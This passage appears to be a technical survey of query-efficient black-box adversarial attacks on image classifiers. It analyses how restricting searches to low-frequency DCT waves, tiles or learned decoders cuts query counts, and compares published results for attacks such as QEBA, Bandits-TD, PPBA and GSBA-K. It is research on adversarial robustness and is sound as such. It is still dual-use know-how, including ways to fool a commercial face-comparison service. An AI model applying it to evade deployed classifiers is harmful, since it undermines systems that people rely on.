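The gain from searching a subspace is its share of the gradient's energy divided by its share of the dimensions. A randomly chosen subspace with k of the d dimensions captures only about k/d of the energy, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *QEBA*, so its gain is about 1. Searching fewer dimensions therefore doesn't help by itself. An experiment in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) supports this. With 1,000 queries per image against an ImageNet ResNet-50, low-frequency waves gave a much higher success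 rate than a similar number of random vectors.

The same ratio applies to the number of queries. Suppose the attacker measures the slopes along q perpendicular directions and combines them into an estimate of g. The directions' squared cosines with g add up to the estimate's squared cosine with g, which is expected to be q/d in the full space and qρ²/k in the subspace. Reaching a squared cosine of C² therefore takes about C²d measurements in the full space and C²k/ρ² in the subspace. But an estimate built from directions in the subspace stays in the subspace, so its cosine with g can't exceed ρ.

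Attackers usually draw directions independently, so the directions are only roughly perpendicular. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, give a general formula for the accuracy of such estimates. Applied to a subspace, it gives an effective squared cosine of

ρ² · q / (q + k − 1).

This is close to qρ²/k when q is small and approaches ρ² when q is large.

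An attacker with no information about the gradient can't do much better than this in the full space. Ilyas and colleagues prove that a common estimator, natural evolution strategies (NES), performs almost as well as least squares, which is optimal for an arbitrary gradient. They also consider methods that recover a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero, but loss gradients don't appear to have that structure. To save queries, the attacker needs prior knowledge of where the gradient's energy lies.

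### A worked example

The invented gradient from the discussion of measurement has power 1/(1 + (r/20)²) per wave at radius r. Waves within 14 cycles make up 1/64 of those within 112 cycles but contain about 11% of the energy, so the gain is about 7. The attacker therefore benefits from searching only these waves, even though most of the gradient's energy lies above the cutoff.

The table applies this profile to an image with 150,528 values. The last four columns give the effective cosine after q slope measurements and its upper limit, ρ.

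| Cutoff (cycles) | Dimensions | Captured energy | Gain | q = 50 | q = 1,000 | q = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 147 | 0.9% | 8.9 | 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 588 | 3.3% | 8.5 | 0.051 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 2,352 | 11% | 7.3 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 28 | 9,408 | 31% | 5.0 | 0.041 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 56 | 37,632 | 63% | 2.5 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
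| 112 | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1 |

The smallest subspace has the largest gain, but it soon reaches its limit. Of the cutoffs shown, 7 cycles is best for 50 measurements, 14 for 1,000 and 28 for 10,000.

*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same trade-off for attackers who see only labels. Its lower bound on the cosine rises with the captured length of the gradient and falls with the number of dimensions, so the bound is usually largest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The number that maximizes the bound may not be the best in practice, but intermediate numbers also worked better in the paper's experiments.

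### Estimating the gradient from labels alone

Li and colleagues studied a decision-based attack that starts from an image x on the boundary between two classes. Let S be the score of the class the attacker wants minus the highest other score, so that S is zero at x. The attacker tries B small steps of length δ in random directions u₁ to u_B and records φ = +1 if the model returns the wanted class and −1 otherwise. The gradient estimate is

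(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The gradient of S changes at a rate of at most L near x.
- The B sampled directions are perpendicular to one another.
- The vectors that span the subspace are perpendicular and have length one.

As δ shrinks toward zero, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient approaches

c · ρ · √(B/k),

where c is between 2/π and 1. For large k, the exact value of c is close to √(2/π), or 0.80. The squared cosine is thus c²ρ²B/k, and the gain from restricting the search is again ρ²d/k. Because c² is about 0.64, using only labels instead of slopes raises the number of queries needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 1.6.

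For a finite step, the formula is an upper bound. The lower bound multiplies it by

2(1 − w²)^((k−1)/2) − 1, where w = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖).

This factor accounts for curvature. A step of length δ changes S by δ times the slope, plus a curvature term of at most Lδ²/2, which can flip the sign of the change if the slope is small. The proof treats the subspace as a smaller space where the gradient has length ρ‖∇S‖, so w should have that projected length in its denominator. The bound by Zhang and colleagues does use it.

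With this correction, a dense subspace has another advantage. The typical slope along a random direction in it is √gain times as large as in the full space, so fewer signs are wrong if the curvature is similar in both.

Li and colleagues give a numerical example with B = 100. The expected cosine is about 0.02 in the full space of 150,528 dimensions. For a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, they report ρ = 0.5 and a cosine of about 0.06. Their formula gives only 0.04 with ρ = 0.5, but it gives 0.06 if 0.5 is the captured energy ρ², which may be what they meant. The gain is 4 if ρ = 0.5 and 8 if ρ² = 0.5.

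### Estimating the gain for an ImageNet model

Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed ℓ2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet images and tested them on a ResNet-50. They restricted the noise to the lowest fraction r of DCT frequencies along each axis, which leaves r² of the dimensions. The noise caused misclassification most often near r = 1/8, a cutoff of 14 cycles across the image, and least often when it was unrestricted.

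Small random noise changes the loss by an amount proportional to ρ/√k, so the best cutoff should be the one with the highest average energy per wave. Raising the cutoff increases that average only while the added waves have more energy than the average of those already included. An optimum near 14 cycles therefore suggests that energy per wave peaks below 14 cycles but above the very lowest frequencies. This is consistent with the single-wave maps for ImageNet, where the lowest frequencies do little damage. The inference is rough, because random noise has to be large to fool a classifier, and the slope at the original image may not apply that far away.

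Guo and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They restricted it to the same subspaces:

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

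At r = 1/8, the mean squared error is 2.5 times as large as in the full space. In a linear model, the shortest perturbation within a subspace is 1/ρ times as long as the shortest one overall, so its mean squared error is 1/ρ² times as large. Under that model, ρ² is about 0.40 and the gain is about 26. These are estimates, because Guo and colleagues did not measure the captured energy directly and a real network isn't linear.

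The smaller ratios are harder to interpret. The subspace for 1/32 lies inside the one for 1/16, so it can't contain a smaller successful perturbation for the same image. The average perturbation is slightly smaller at 1/32 probably because the average leaves out the images the attack failed to fool, which were 44% of the total. At r = 1/16, the linear calculation gives a gain of 44, which doesn't fit the noise experiment's optimum near 1/8. Leaving out failures may inflate this estimate too, although they are only 4.5% of the images.

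### Measured savings

Guo and colleagues then restricted two query attacks to low frequencies. The boundary attack uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original picture, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified. The NES attack estimates the gradient from the loss and targets a chosen class. Cheng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running one score-based attack with and without a restriction to 7,500 dimensions. Their subspace uses tiling, meaning blocks of pixels that share one value, instead of waves.

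| Attack | Target | Full space | Restricted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, median | ResNet-50 | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 |
| NES, median | ResNet-50 | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 |
| Random gradient estimates, mean | ResNet-50 | 673 | 429 | 1.6 |
| Random gradient estimates, mean | VGG-16 | 749 | 372 | 2.0 |
| Random gradient estimates, mean | Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 910 | 1.4 |

For the boundary attack, the medians are the number of queries needed to bring the mean squared error below 0.001. The saving was larger at a stricter target. The ordinary attack needed 14,217 queries on average to reach an average ℓ2 size of 6.98, while the restricted one needed 2,926, a ratio of 4.9.

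None of these savings is close to 26. For NES, the choice of ratio explains most of the difference. Guo and colleagues used r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the dimensions. Captured energy can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed 4.

### Why the query count falls by less than the gain

Suppose each step of an attack uses a fixed number of queries to estimate the gradient, then moves a fixed distance η along the estimate. If the estimate has cosine c with the gradient g and the loss is linear, each step raises the loss by ηc‖g‖, so the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1/c. Since c grows as the square root of the gain, a gain of 16 reduces the query count by a factor of 4.

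The attacker also has to take longer steps to get the full benefit. The unhelpful parts of separate estimates are nearly perpendicular, so after T steps the perturbation's length is about η√T and its cosine is about c√T. If the attacker sets η so that the perturbation reaches the size limit just as it succeeds, T is proportional to 1/c², so the number of steps falls by the same factor that c² rises.

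This square-root rule fits several of the results, although applying it to them is an inference:

- For NES, a gain of at most 4 allows a saving of at most 2. The measured ratio of 1.8 would follow from a captured energy of about 0.81, which is plausible at r = 1/2. The attack used an ℓ∞ limit, so the ℓ2 calculation is only a guide.
- Li and colleagues compared their method with HopSkipJump, the full-space attack on which they based it. Both used 100 queries per estimate and the same rule for step length. On 50 pairs of ImageNet images, the low-frequency version brought the mean squared error below 0.001 for 42% of pairs after 5,000 queries and 76% after 10,000. HopSkipJump reached 50% after 10,000 and 84% after 20,000. The saving is therefore slightly less than a factor of 2, and a gain of 4 predicts 2.
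- Cheng and colleagues used 50 random directions per estimate and a step length of 2. On ResNet-50, 673 queries correspond to about 13 steps and a perturbation length of about 7, well below the limit of 12.3, so the attack had no need to use its full allowance.

The square-root rule doesn't fully explain the results of Cheng and colleagues. Their restriction reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of 20 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and by a factor of 36 for Inception-v3. Under the rule, the measured savings imply captured energies of only 12% for ResNet-50, 20% for VGG-16 and 6% for Inception-v3. The blocks may capture less energy than smooth waves do, or the linear model may omit something important.

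Curvature is a likely explanation because it limits how far an attacker can move before the gradient estimate is out of date, so longer steps may not work. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack, so an estimate remains useful for the next step but may lose much of its value over many steps. The effect may also depend on whether the attack is targeted. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that decision boundaries curve differently in targeted and untargeted attacks, so the same gain could save different numbers of queries.

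In the boundary-attack comparison, Guo and colleagues changed more than the frequencies. The ordinary attack makes two queries per iteration, one after adding noise and one after moving toward the original image. The low-frequency version makes only one and keeps the size of its noise step fixed instead of adjusting it. The median number of iterations falls from about 2,010 to 1,128, a ratio of only 1.8, and the fixed step size may account for some of that drop.

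Both versions also approach the original image gradually, initially shrinking the perturbation by 1% per iteration. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 230 accepted steps, however good the directions are. The attack adjusts the rate as it runs, so 230 is not a strict minimum, but a better subspace doesn't directly reduce the number of steps.

The subspace limits the cosine to 0.63, but this had little effect at a mean squared error of 0.001. That target is 36 times the average white-box minimum, so a cosine of 0.17 is enough in a linear model. A single gradient estimate would reach 0.17 with about 4,300 slope measurements in the full space and about 175 in the subspace, a ratio of about 25, which is almost the full gain of 26. The limit would matter with a much smaller target, and below about 0.00007 the average image would have no successful perturbation in the subspace.

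### Choosing the cutoff

Guo and colleagues selected the boundary attack's cutoff separately for each image. They started runs with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and stopped the less successful half every 500 iterations until one ratio remained. This protects the attacker from a poor choice but uses queries on runs that are later abandoned. If the reported medians include those queries, they account for part of the gap between the predicted and measured savings.

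With fixed ratios, the higher cutoffs made rapid progress for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while the lower ones were slower but kept improving. The worked example shows the opposite order, with higher cutoffs doing better at larger query counts. The results probably differ because the boundary attack tries one random step at a time, with a noise size of 0.2, and doesn't average its measurements.

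If the step size of 0.2 is relative to the current perturbation's length, adding a perpendicular step and rescaling to the old length shrinks the component along the existing direction by about 2%. In a linear model, the new step makes up for this loss only if its cosine with the gradient is at least a tenth of the current perturbation's cosine. This condition becomes harder to meet as the perturbation improves, especially in a large subspace with less energy per wave. This could explain the stall, but not why the higher cutoffs start faster.

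Zhang and colleagues instead choose one cutoff for each target model. They begin with a 7 × 7 grid of values, enlarge it to the full image size, and run the attack on ten pairs of images with about 1,000 queries per pair. They keep doubling the grid's width until the average result gets worse. Trying widths of 7, 14, 28 and 56 takes about 40,000 queries, so the search saves queries overall only for an attacker with many images to perturb.

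The best size was 28 × 28 for ResNet-18 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces, and 56 × 56 for a commercial face-comparison service.

A 28 × 28 grid can represent waves up to 14 cycles, so the ImageNet result agrees with the best ratio for random noise. The agreement across datasets is less informative because Zhang and colleagues enlarged the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 before training and attacking the models. A cutoff of 14 cycles removes very little from a CIFAR-10 image, which can only represent waves up to 16 cycles. An attack can therefore benefit from using "low" frequencies on enlarged CIFAR-10 images even if models trained at the original size are most sensitive to fine detail.

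An attacker can also sample some directions within the subspace more often than others. Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on the gradients of five other models and used its outputs as search directions. With 2,000 queries, this attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the low-frequency version of QEBA. On ImageNet, the success rates were 54% for the generator, 52% for QEBA and 24% for HopSkipJump.

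A score-based attacker could estimate the gain before choosing a cutoff. The average squared slope along random directions is ‖g‖²/d in the full space and ρ²‖g‖²/k in a subspace, so dividing the second by the first gives the gain. Cheng and colleagues use a similar calculation, with ten random slopes, to estimate the gradient's length. With 100 slopes for each average, the typical error in the gain would be about 20%, small enough to distinguish a gain of 5 from no gain. The estimate measures only the energy per wave at one image and doesn't show whether the subspace contains a small enough successful perturbation.

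More recent attacks still use a fixed low-frequency subspace. Reza and colleagues draw their search directions from the lowest quarter of the DCT range along each axis, which is 6.25% of the coefficients, and combine this with confidence scores measured at the decision boundary. In their tests, estimates based on scores outperformed estimates based only on labels when the attacker targeted a specific class.

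### When the restriction fails

A subspace can be too small to contain a successful perturbation, however much energy each of its waves has. In the white-box test by Guo and colleagues, the success rate fell from 100% at r = 1/8 to 56% at r = 1/32. Extra queries within the smaller subspace would probably not make the attack succeed on most of the remaining images, because a white-box attack already has the exact gradient.

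Searching only low frequencies can also take more queries if the gradient has less energy per wave there. If the lowest quarter of the waves contains only 10% of the energy, the gain is 0.4, and an estimate of a given accuracy takes 2.5 times as many queries as in the full space. Standard CIFAR-10 models at their original size may have such profiles. Searching only the upper three-quarters of the waves would then give a gain of just 1.2, whereas low-frequency bands can offer large gains because they contain so few waves.

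CLIP is an intermediate case. If its low band ends at 30 cycles, as assumed earlier, the gain is only about 1.8, and the cosine can't exceed 0.32.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that restricting an attack to low frequencies "only hurts performance" against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the success rate of a white-box attack fell from 54.6% with all 32 DCT frequencies along each axis to 46.4% with the lowest 16, 37.0% with the lowest 8 and 26.5% with the lowest 4.

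But a white-box attacker knows the whole gradient and gains nothing from searching fewer dimensions, so this test shows only how much the restriction lowers the attack's success rate. When restricted to the lowest 8 frequencies along each axis, a sixteenth of the waves, the attack still succeeded about two-thirds as often as it did without the restriction. Adversarially trained models are also most sensitive to low frequencies, so a query attack on this model might still benefit from the restriction when the size limit is loose enough.

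## How much do tiling and other smoothness assumptions save in practice?

In tests on ImageNet models where only the search space changes, restricting the search to smooth perturbations cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4, and attacks usually succeed more often. Tiles, interpolated grids and low-frequency waves give similar reductions, so the exact form of smoothness matters little. Better optimization can give a further reduction of similar size, so the query count of a new attack usually reflects both its smoothness assumption and its optimizer.

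### Tiling

Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and Ilyas and colleagues found that neighboring entries of the input gradient do too. They replaced each entry of the gradient with the average of its k × k tile, separately for each color channel, and measured the cosine between the result and the original gradient. Over 5,000 random ImageNet images, the cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles. If neighboring entries were unrelated, it would be only about 1/k, or 0.17 for 6 × 6 tiles.

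In a tiled attack, the attacker chooses one number per tile in each color channel and copies it to every pixel in the tile. Tiles of k × k pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of k². For a 224 × 224 color image, 8 × 8 tiles reduce the 150,528 values to 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352, a factor of 64. Block averaging projects the gradient onto the set of tiled patterns, so the cosine between the gradient and its block average equals ρ, the square root of the fraction of the gradient's energy that tiled patterns capture.

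### Carrying an estimate from step to step

Bandits-TD, the attack that Ilyas and colleagues built on this idea, also assumes that the gradient changes little between steps. (T stands for time and D for data; "bandit" refers to methods that learn only from the result of each action they try.) Under an ℓ2 limit, it works as follows:

1. Keep a running estimate v of the gradient, with one value per tile, starting at zero.
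2. Draw a random vector u of the same size. Query the loss at x + ε·T(v + δu) and at x + ε·T(v − δu), where T copies each value across its tile and ε and δ are small. Call the two losses L₊ and L₋.
3. Update the estimate: v ← v + η · (L₊ − L₋)/(εδ) · u.
4. Move the picture a fixed distance along Tv and repeat, keeping v.

(The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would make the attack lower the loss.)

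If the loss is linear near x, v cancels out of the difference, and L₊ − L₋ ≈ 2εδ⟨g, Tu⟩. Each update therefore adds an estimate of the tiled gradient from one random direction, and v is the running total. The NES attack instead makes a fresh estimate at every step, using 10 random samples under the ℓ2 limit and 100 under the ℓ∞ limit. Old measurements remain useful because gradients at successive steps are similar. These gradients are clearly correlated even when the step length is 4.0, a typical limit for a whole perturbation.

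The ℓ∞ version keeps the values of v between −1 and 1 and moves the picture along their signs.

### The effect on Inception-v3

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version of the attack without tiling, called Bandits-T. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of tiling, although the researchers tuned the settings by grid search. They attacked 10,000 images with at most 10,000 queries each. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduced the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

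| Attack | Limit | Mean queries, successes only | Failures | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits-T | ℓ∞ | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandits-TD | ℓ∞ | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits-T | ℓ2 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits-TD | ℓ2 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

Tiling reduces the average number of queries per successful attack by a factor of 1.6 under the ℓ∞ limit and 1.4 under the ℓ2 limit. These averages understate the benefit, because the tiled attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. If we count every failure as 10,000 queries, the factors rise to 1.8 and 1.6. On the images where NES succeeded, tiling reduces queries by factors of 1.7 and 2.4, while carrying the gradient estimate from one step to the next reduces them by factors of only 1.4 and 1.2.

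Tiling also cuts the failure rate by half or more, even though the tiled attack is limited to a smaller set of perturbations. Successful perturbations must therefore exist for many of the images on which the untiled attack fails, but it runs out of queries before finding them.

The benefit may depend on tuning. Ilyas and colleagues reused the Inception-v3 settings on VGG-16. Under the ℓ2 limit, Bandits-TD failed on 17.2% of images and NES failed on 11.6%. They did not report Bandits-T for that model, so we can't tell whether tiling caused the higher failure rate.

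### How tiles differ from a low-pass filter

A tiled pattern is constant inside each tile and jumps at the edges, and a sharp jump contains high frequencies. An attacker can avoid the jumps by interpolating between grid points or by using only slow waves. The difference is easy to calculate for a 224-pixel image filled from 2,352 independent random numbers:

| Pattern | Share of power at or below 14 cycles in both directions |
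|---|---|
| 8 × 8 tiles | about 60% |
| Bilinear interpolation from a 28 × 28 grid | about 90% |
| The lowest 28 DCT waves along each axis | 100% |

Tiles also represent the higher-frequency waves in this range poorly. A horizontal or vertical wave of 14 cycles has a period of 16 pixels, or two tiles. Block averaging keeps about 82% of its squared length if the wave crosses zero at the tile edges, but nothing if the wave is shifted by half a tile. The average over all positions is about 41%.

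For the invented gradient in the earlier worked example, 8 × 8 tiles capture about 80% as much energy as the same number of low-frequency DCT waves. By the square-root rule from the previous section, an attack with tiles would need about 12% more queries.

Tiles have an advantage under an ℓ∞ limit, where attackers usually take the sign of each value in their estimate. A tiled estimate stays tiled after this step, but a low-frequency estimate gains high frequencies and no longer lies in the low-frequency subspace.

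The sharp edges may also help. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build perturbations from small blocks partly because they consider networks more vulnerable to the artifacts that blocks create. Their experiments do not separate the effect of the edges from that of the smooth interiors.

### Waves, grids and principal components

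Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, replaced tiles with a matrix that turns a short list of numbers into low-frequency DCT waves. They call it a sensing matrix, a term from compressed sensing, but it only restricts the search to chosen waves. They used 1,500 waves for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception-v3. They also added the matrix to NES and Bandits-T without changing the rest of either attack.

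QEBA, by Li, Xu and colleagues, restricts the label-only attack HopSkipJump to one of three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. The first consists of bilinear interpolations from a 56 × 56 grid, and the second of the lowest quarter of DCT frequencies along each axis. The third contains the principal components of gradients from five other models, the directions in which those gradients vary most. This third subspace uses 280,000 images and doesn't assume smoothness.

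GSBA-K, by Reza and colleagues, uses the same quarter of the DCT range. It adds low-frequency noise near the decision boundary, weights each noise pattern by its effect on the scores, and uses the resulting direction to search along a semicircle for a smaller perturbation. The K refers to attacks that change the K highest-scoring classes at once. In the test below, the attack had to make a chosen pair of classes score highest.

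| Base attack and model | Search space | Dimensions | Measure | Full space | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, ResNet-50 | DCT waves | 1,500 | Mean queries | 1,521 | 1,125 |
| Bandits-T, ResNet-50 | Tiles | 7,500 | Mean queries | 1,306 | 970 |
| Bandits-T, ResNet-50 | DCT waves | 1,500 | Mean queries | 1,306 | 867 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-18 | Bilinear grid | 9,408 | Success | 50% | 74% |
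| HopSkipJump, ResNet-18 | DCT waves | 9,408 | Success | 50% | 76% |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-18 | Principal components | 9,408 | Success | 50% | 74% |
| GSBA-K, ResNet-50 | DCT waves | 9,408 | Median ℓ2 size | 10.30 | 5.72 |

The mean query counts in the first three rows treat each failure as 2,000 queries. HopSkipJump succeeds if it reaches a mean squared error below 0.001 within 10,000 queries. The GSBA-K sizes are those reached after 8,000 queries.

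Assuming smoothness reduces the average number of queries by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 in the first three rows. The true factors are probably larger, because a failed attack counts as 2,000 queries, however many more it would have needed. As a control, Li, Ji and colleagues tried a random matrix with NES, and the average hardly changed, from 1,521 to 1,511. This supports the earlier point that reducing the number of dimensions doesn't help unless the subspace captures enough of the gradient.

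DCT waves needed 11% fewer queries than tiles on ResNet-50, 10% fewer on VGG-16 and 2% fewer on Inception-v3. The two subspaces differ in size, so the shapes may not be the cause. In QEBA, where the sizes match, the bilinear and DCT versions differ by one pair of images out of 50. At a stricter target, a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bilinear, DCT and principal-component versions succeeded on 32%, 30% and 20% of pairs within 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump needed 20,000 queries to reach 28%, so the bilinear and DCT versions again needed about half as many.

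Restricting GSBA-K to low frequencies also saves more than half of the queries. The restricted attack reached a median size of 9.29 after 4,000 queries, smaller than the full-space attack's 10.30 after 8,000. Reza and colleagues tried five cutoffs, and the median size was 8.47 when they kept the lowest half of the frequencies along each axis, 7.05 for the lowest third, 5.72 for the lowest quarter, 6.40 for the lowest sixth and 6.92 for the lowest eighth. Every cutoff was better than the full space, so an attacker doesn't need to find the best one.

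Li, Ji and colleagues ran BIM, a white-box attack that repeats small gradient steps, with and without their matrix, which restricts perturbations to a subspace. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations fell from 4.03 to 2.06 with the restriction. This shows only that BIM's steps were shorter or more effective under the restriction, because BIM doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. The smallest successful perturbation in the full space can't be larger than the smallest in the subspace, since the full space includes the subspace.

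### Learned decoders

An attacker can learn a set of patterns instead of choosing waves or tiles in advance. AutoZOOM uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs it. Li, Xu and colleagues explain that AutoZOOM trains the autoencoder on natural images, searches over codes and adds the decoder's output to the picture. This works only if useful perturbations resemble patterns the decoder can produce.

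In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the autoencoder on gradients instead. It learns to reconstruct the gradients of a DenseNet-121 on 9,000 images, along with a copy of those gradients weighted by how much each pixel contributes to the prediction. With HopSkipJump, the learned directions reduced the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 1.63 to 1.07 for a vision transformer on ImageNet, and from 2.05 to 1.40 for EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

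The largest saving was on a bird species classifier. To bring accuracy down to 66% with perturbations of ℓ2 size 2, HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries per image, and the version with the decoder needed fewer than 1,000. This tenfold saving doesn't show how much smoothness helps, because the decoder contains information about another model's gradients and the experiments don't compare it with a fixed smooth subspace.

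Liu, Shi and colleagues explain the savings by the low rank of adversarial perturbations, but low rank and low frequency are different properties. Vertical stripes that alternate at every pixel form a matrix of rank one, yet they have the highest possible horizontal frequency. They also prove that the gradient at each image is a combination of no more patterns than there are classes. Those patterns can change from image to image, so the proof doesn't show that an attacker could use one small subspace for all images.

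A control with principal components did about as badly as the unrestricted attack, whereas in QEBA principal components did better. The amount of data may explain the difference. The control required 9,024 components but used only 9,000 gradients, which span at most 9,000 dimensions, while QEBA used 280,000 images.

### Blocks and squares

Some attacks search in blocks but are not limited to a fixed subspace. RayS considers only perturbations in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, divides the list of values into halves, then quarters, then smaller parts, and flips the direction of one part at a time. It keeps a flip if the picture then crosses the decision boundary with a smaller perturbation. The parts eventually shrink to single values, so the search can refine every pixel.

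The parts can be strips rather than squares. If a program stores a 224-pixel image row by row, one thirty-second of the image is 4,704 values, which form a strip of one color channel 21 pixels high and as wide as the image.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, instead starts from the signs of random noise that has the same strength at each frequency as the original picture, measured in small blocks. It treats each run of equal signs as one unit, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units on an ImageNet image. On ResNet-50, this starting pattern crossed the decision boundary at an average ℓ∞ size of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, and most of this gap exists before the search flips any signs.

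The same researchers report that the largest gradient entries are far from smooth. Among the top 2% by size, blocks of entries with the same sign averaged only about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. If entries outside the top 2% end a block, scattered entries would form small blocks whatever their signs, so the measure may exaggerate the lack of smoothness. Still, the local similarity that Ilyas and colleagues found is an average over the whole gradient, and a tile may miss some of the gradient's strongest entries.

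Square Attack adds a small block of noise at a random place and keeps it if the scores move toward a wrong answer. The blocks can overlap, so they don't restrict the final perturbation to a fixed grid. Comparisons with other attacks therefore don't show how much of its efficiency comes from using squares and how much from keeping only the blocks that help.

### Smoothness or better optimization?

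Experiments by Li, Ji and colleagues allow a rough division of the savings. Their attack, PPBA, changes the strength of each wave by −0.01, 0 or +0.01 at every step and keeps the step if the loss improves. It records which changes have helped and makes those more likely in later steps. A simpler version, PRBA, chooses among the same changes at random.

On ResNet-50, adding low-frequency waves to NES lowers the average number of queries from 1,521 to 1,125, a factor of 1.4, and raises the success rate from 52.0% to 79.2%. Replacing NES with PPBA then lowers the average to 668 queries, a further factor of 1.7, and raises the success rate to 84.8%. Smoothness therefore accounts for most of the extra successes here, while better optimization accounts for more than half of the reduction in queries.

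How the savings divide depends partly on the order in which we make the changes. If we switch from NES to Bandits-T first, smoothness saves a factor of 1.5. PPBA's memory of past steps saves a factor of about 1.2 over PRBA. Li, Ji and colleagues did not run PPBA over all frequencies, so its optimizer might be less effective without the frequency restriction.

SimBA-DCT, which adds or subtracts one DCT wave at a time, needed 779 queries in the same test and succeeded on 87.0% of images. Its results are close to PPBA's despite its much simpler search. The comparison doesn't include a version of SimBA that changes individual pixels, so it can't show how much SimBA-DCT gains from using DCT waves.

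ADBA, a label-only attack, uses the same blocks as RayS but compares two flips directly instead of measuring each one's exact distance to the boundary. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, ADBA succeeded on 71.0% of images within 200 queries, while RayS needed 500 to reach 70.5%. Better comparisons alone therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of about 2.5.

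They also combined different starting patterns with different searches against a vision transformer, using at most 500 queries:

| Starting pattern | Equal blocks, as in ADBA | Blocks that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Uniform brightness change | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Noise with the picture's own spectrum | 75.5% | 85.5% |

With equal blocks, a smooth start is much better than Gaussian noise, but using the picture's spectrum is no better than a plain change in brightness. The spectrum helps only when the search keeps its runs of equal sign together. Smoothness and optimization interact in this case, so it would be misleading to credit each with a fixed share of the saving.

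GSBA-K's lead over Square Attack also reflects several differences between the two methods. Reza and colleagues compared them on ResNet-50. In untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 4, their success rates were almost equal, at 74.9% for GSBA-K and 75.2% for Square Attack. With 10,000 queries and a limit of 1, GSBA-K succeeded on 76.8% of images and Square Attack on 58.1%. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and a limit of 4, the rates were 71.6% and 35.5%. Both methods use structured noise, but GSBA-K also estimates a gradient and follows the decision boundary, which may matter most when the limit is tight or the attack is targeted.

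### Which query counts are comparable

The same attack can have very different average query counts depending on the query cap. For Bandits-TD on Inception-v3 under an ℓ2 limit, Ilyas and colleagues report an average of 1,858 queries with a cap of 10,000 per image. Li, Ji and colleagues report 701 under what they describe as the same limit, with a cap of 2,000. The lower cap excluded successful attacks that needed more than 2,000 queries from the average and raised the failure rate from 15.5% to 44.1%.

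Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can reverse the ranking of two methods. On VGG-16 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Bandits-TD averaged 238 queries per success and PPBA averaged 337. But Bandits-TD failed more often, and when each failure is counted as 2,000 queries, its average rises to 454 and PPBA's to 367.

Query counts are therefore comparable only when the images, model, perturbation limit, type of target, type of output (scores or labels), query cap and treatment of failures are the same. Success rates at several caps are more informative than a single average because they show whether an attack is fast on easy images or still succeeds on hard ones.

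Even when attacks share a test, the choice of settings can favor one of them. Reza and colleagues found that SimBA-DCT and PPBA, at their default settings, often produced perturbations larger than the study's limits allowed. They reduced PPBA's step from 0.01 to 0.001 and set SimBA-DCT's to 0.1. Because SimBA-DCT's waves are perpendicular, it needs at least 400 accepted steps of that size to reach a perturbation of ℓ2 size 2. Smaller steps help an attack stay within a tight limit but can make it look slow under a loose one.

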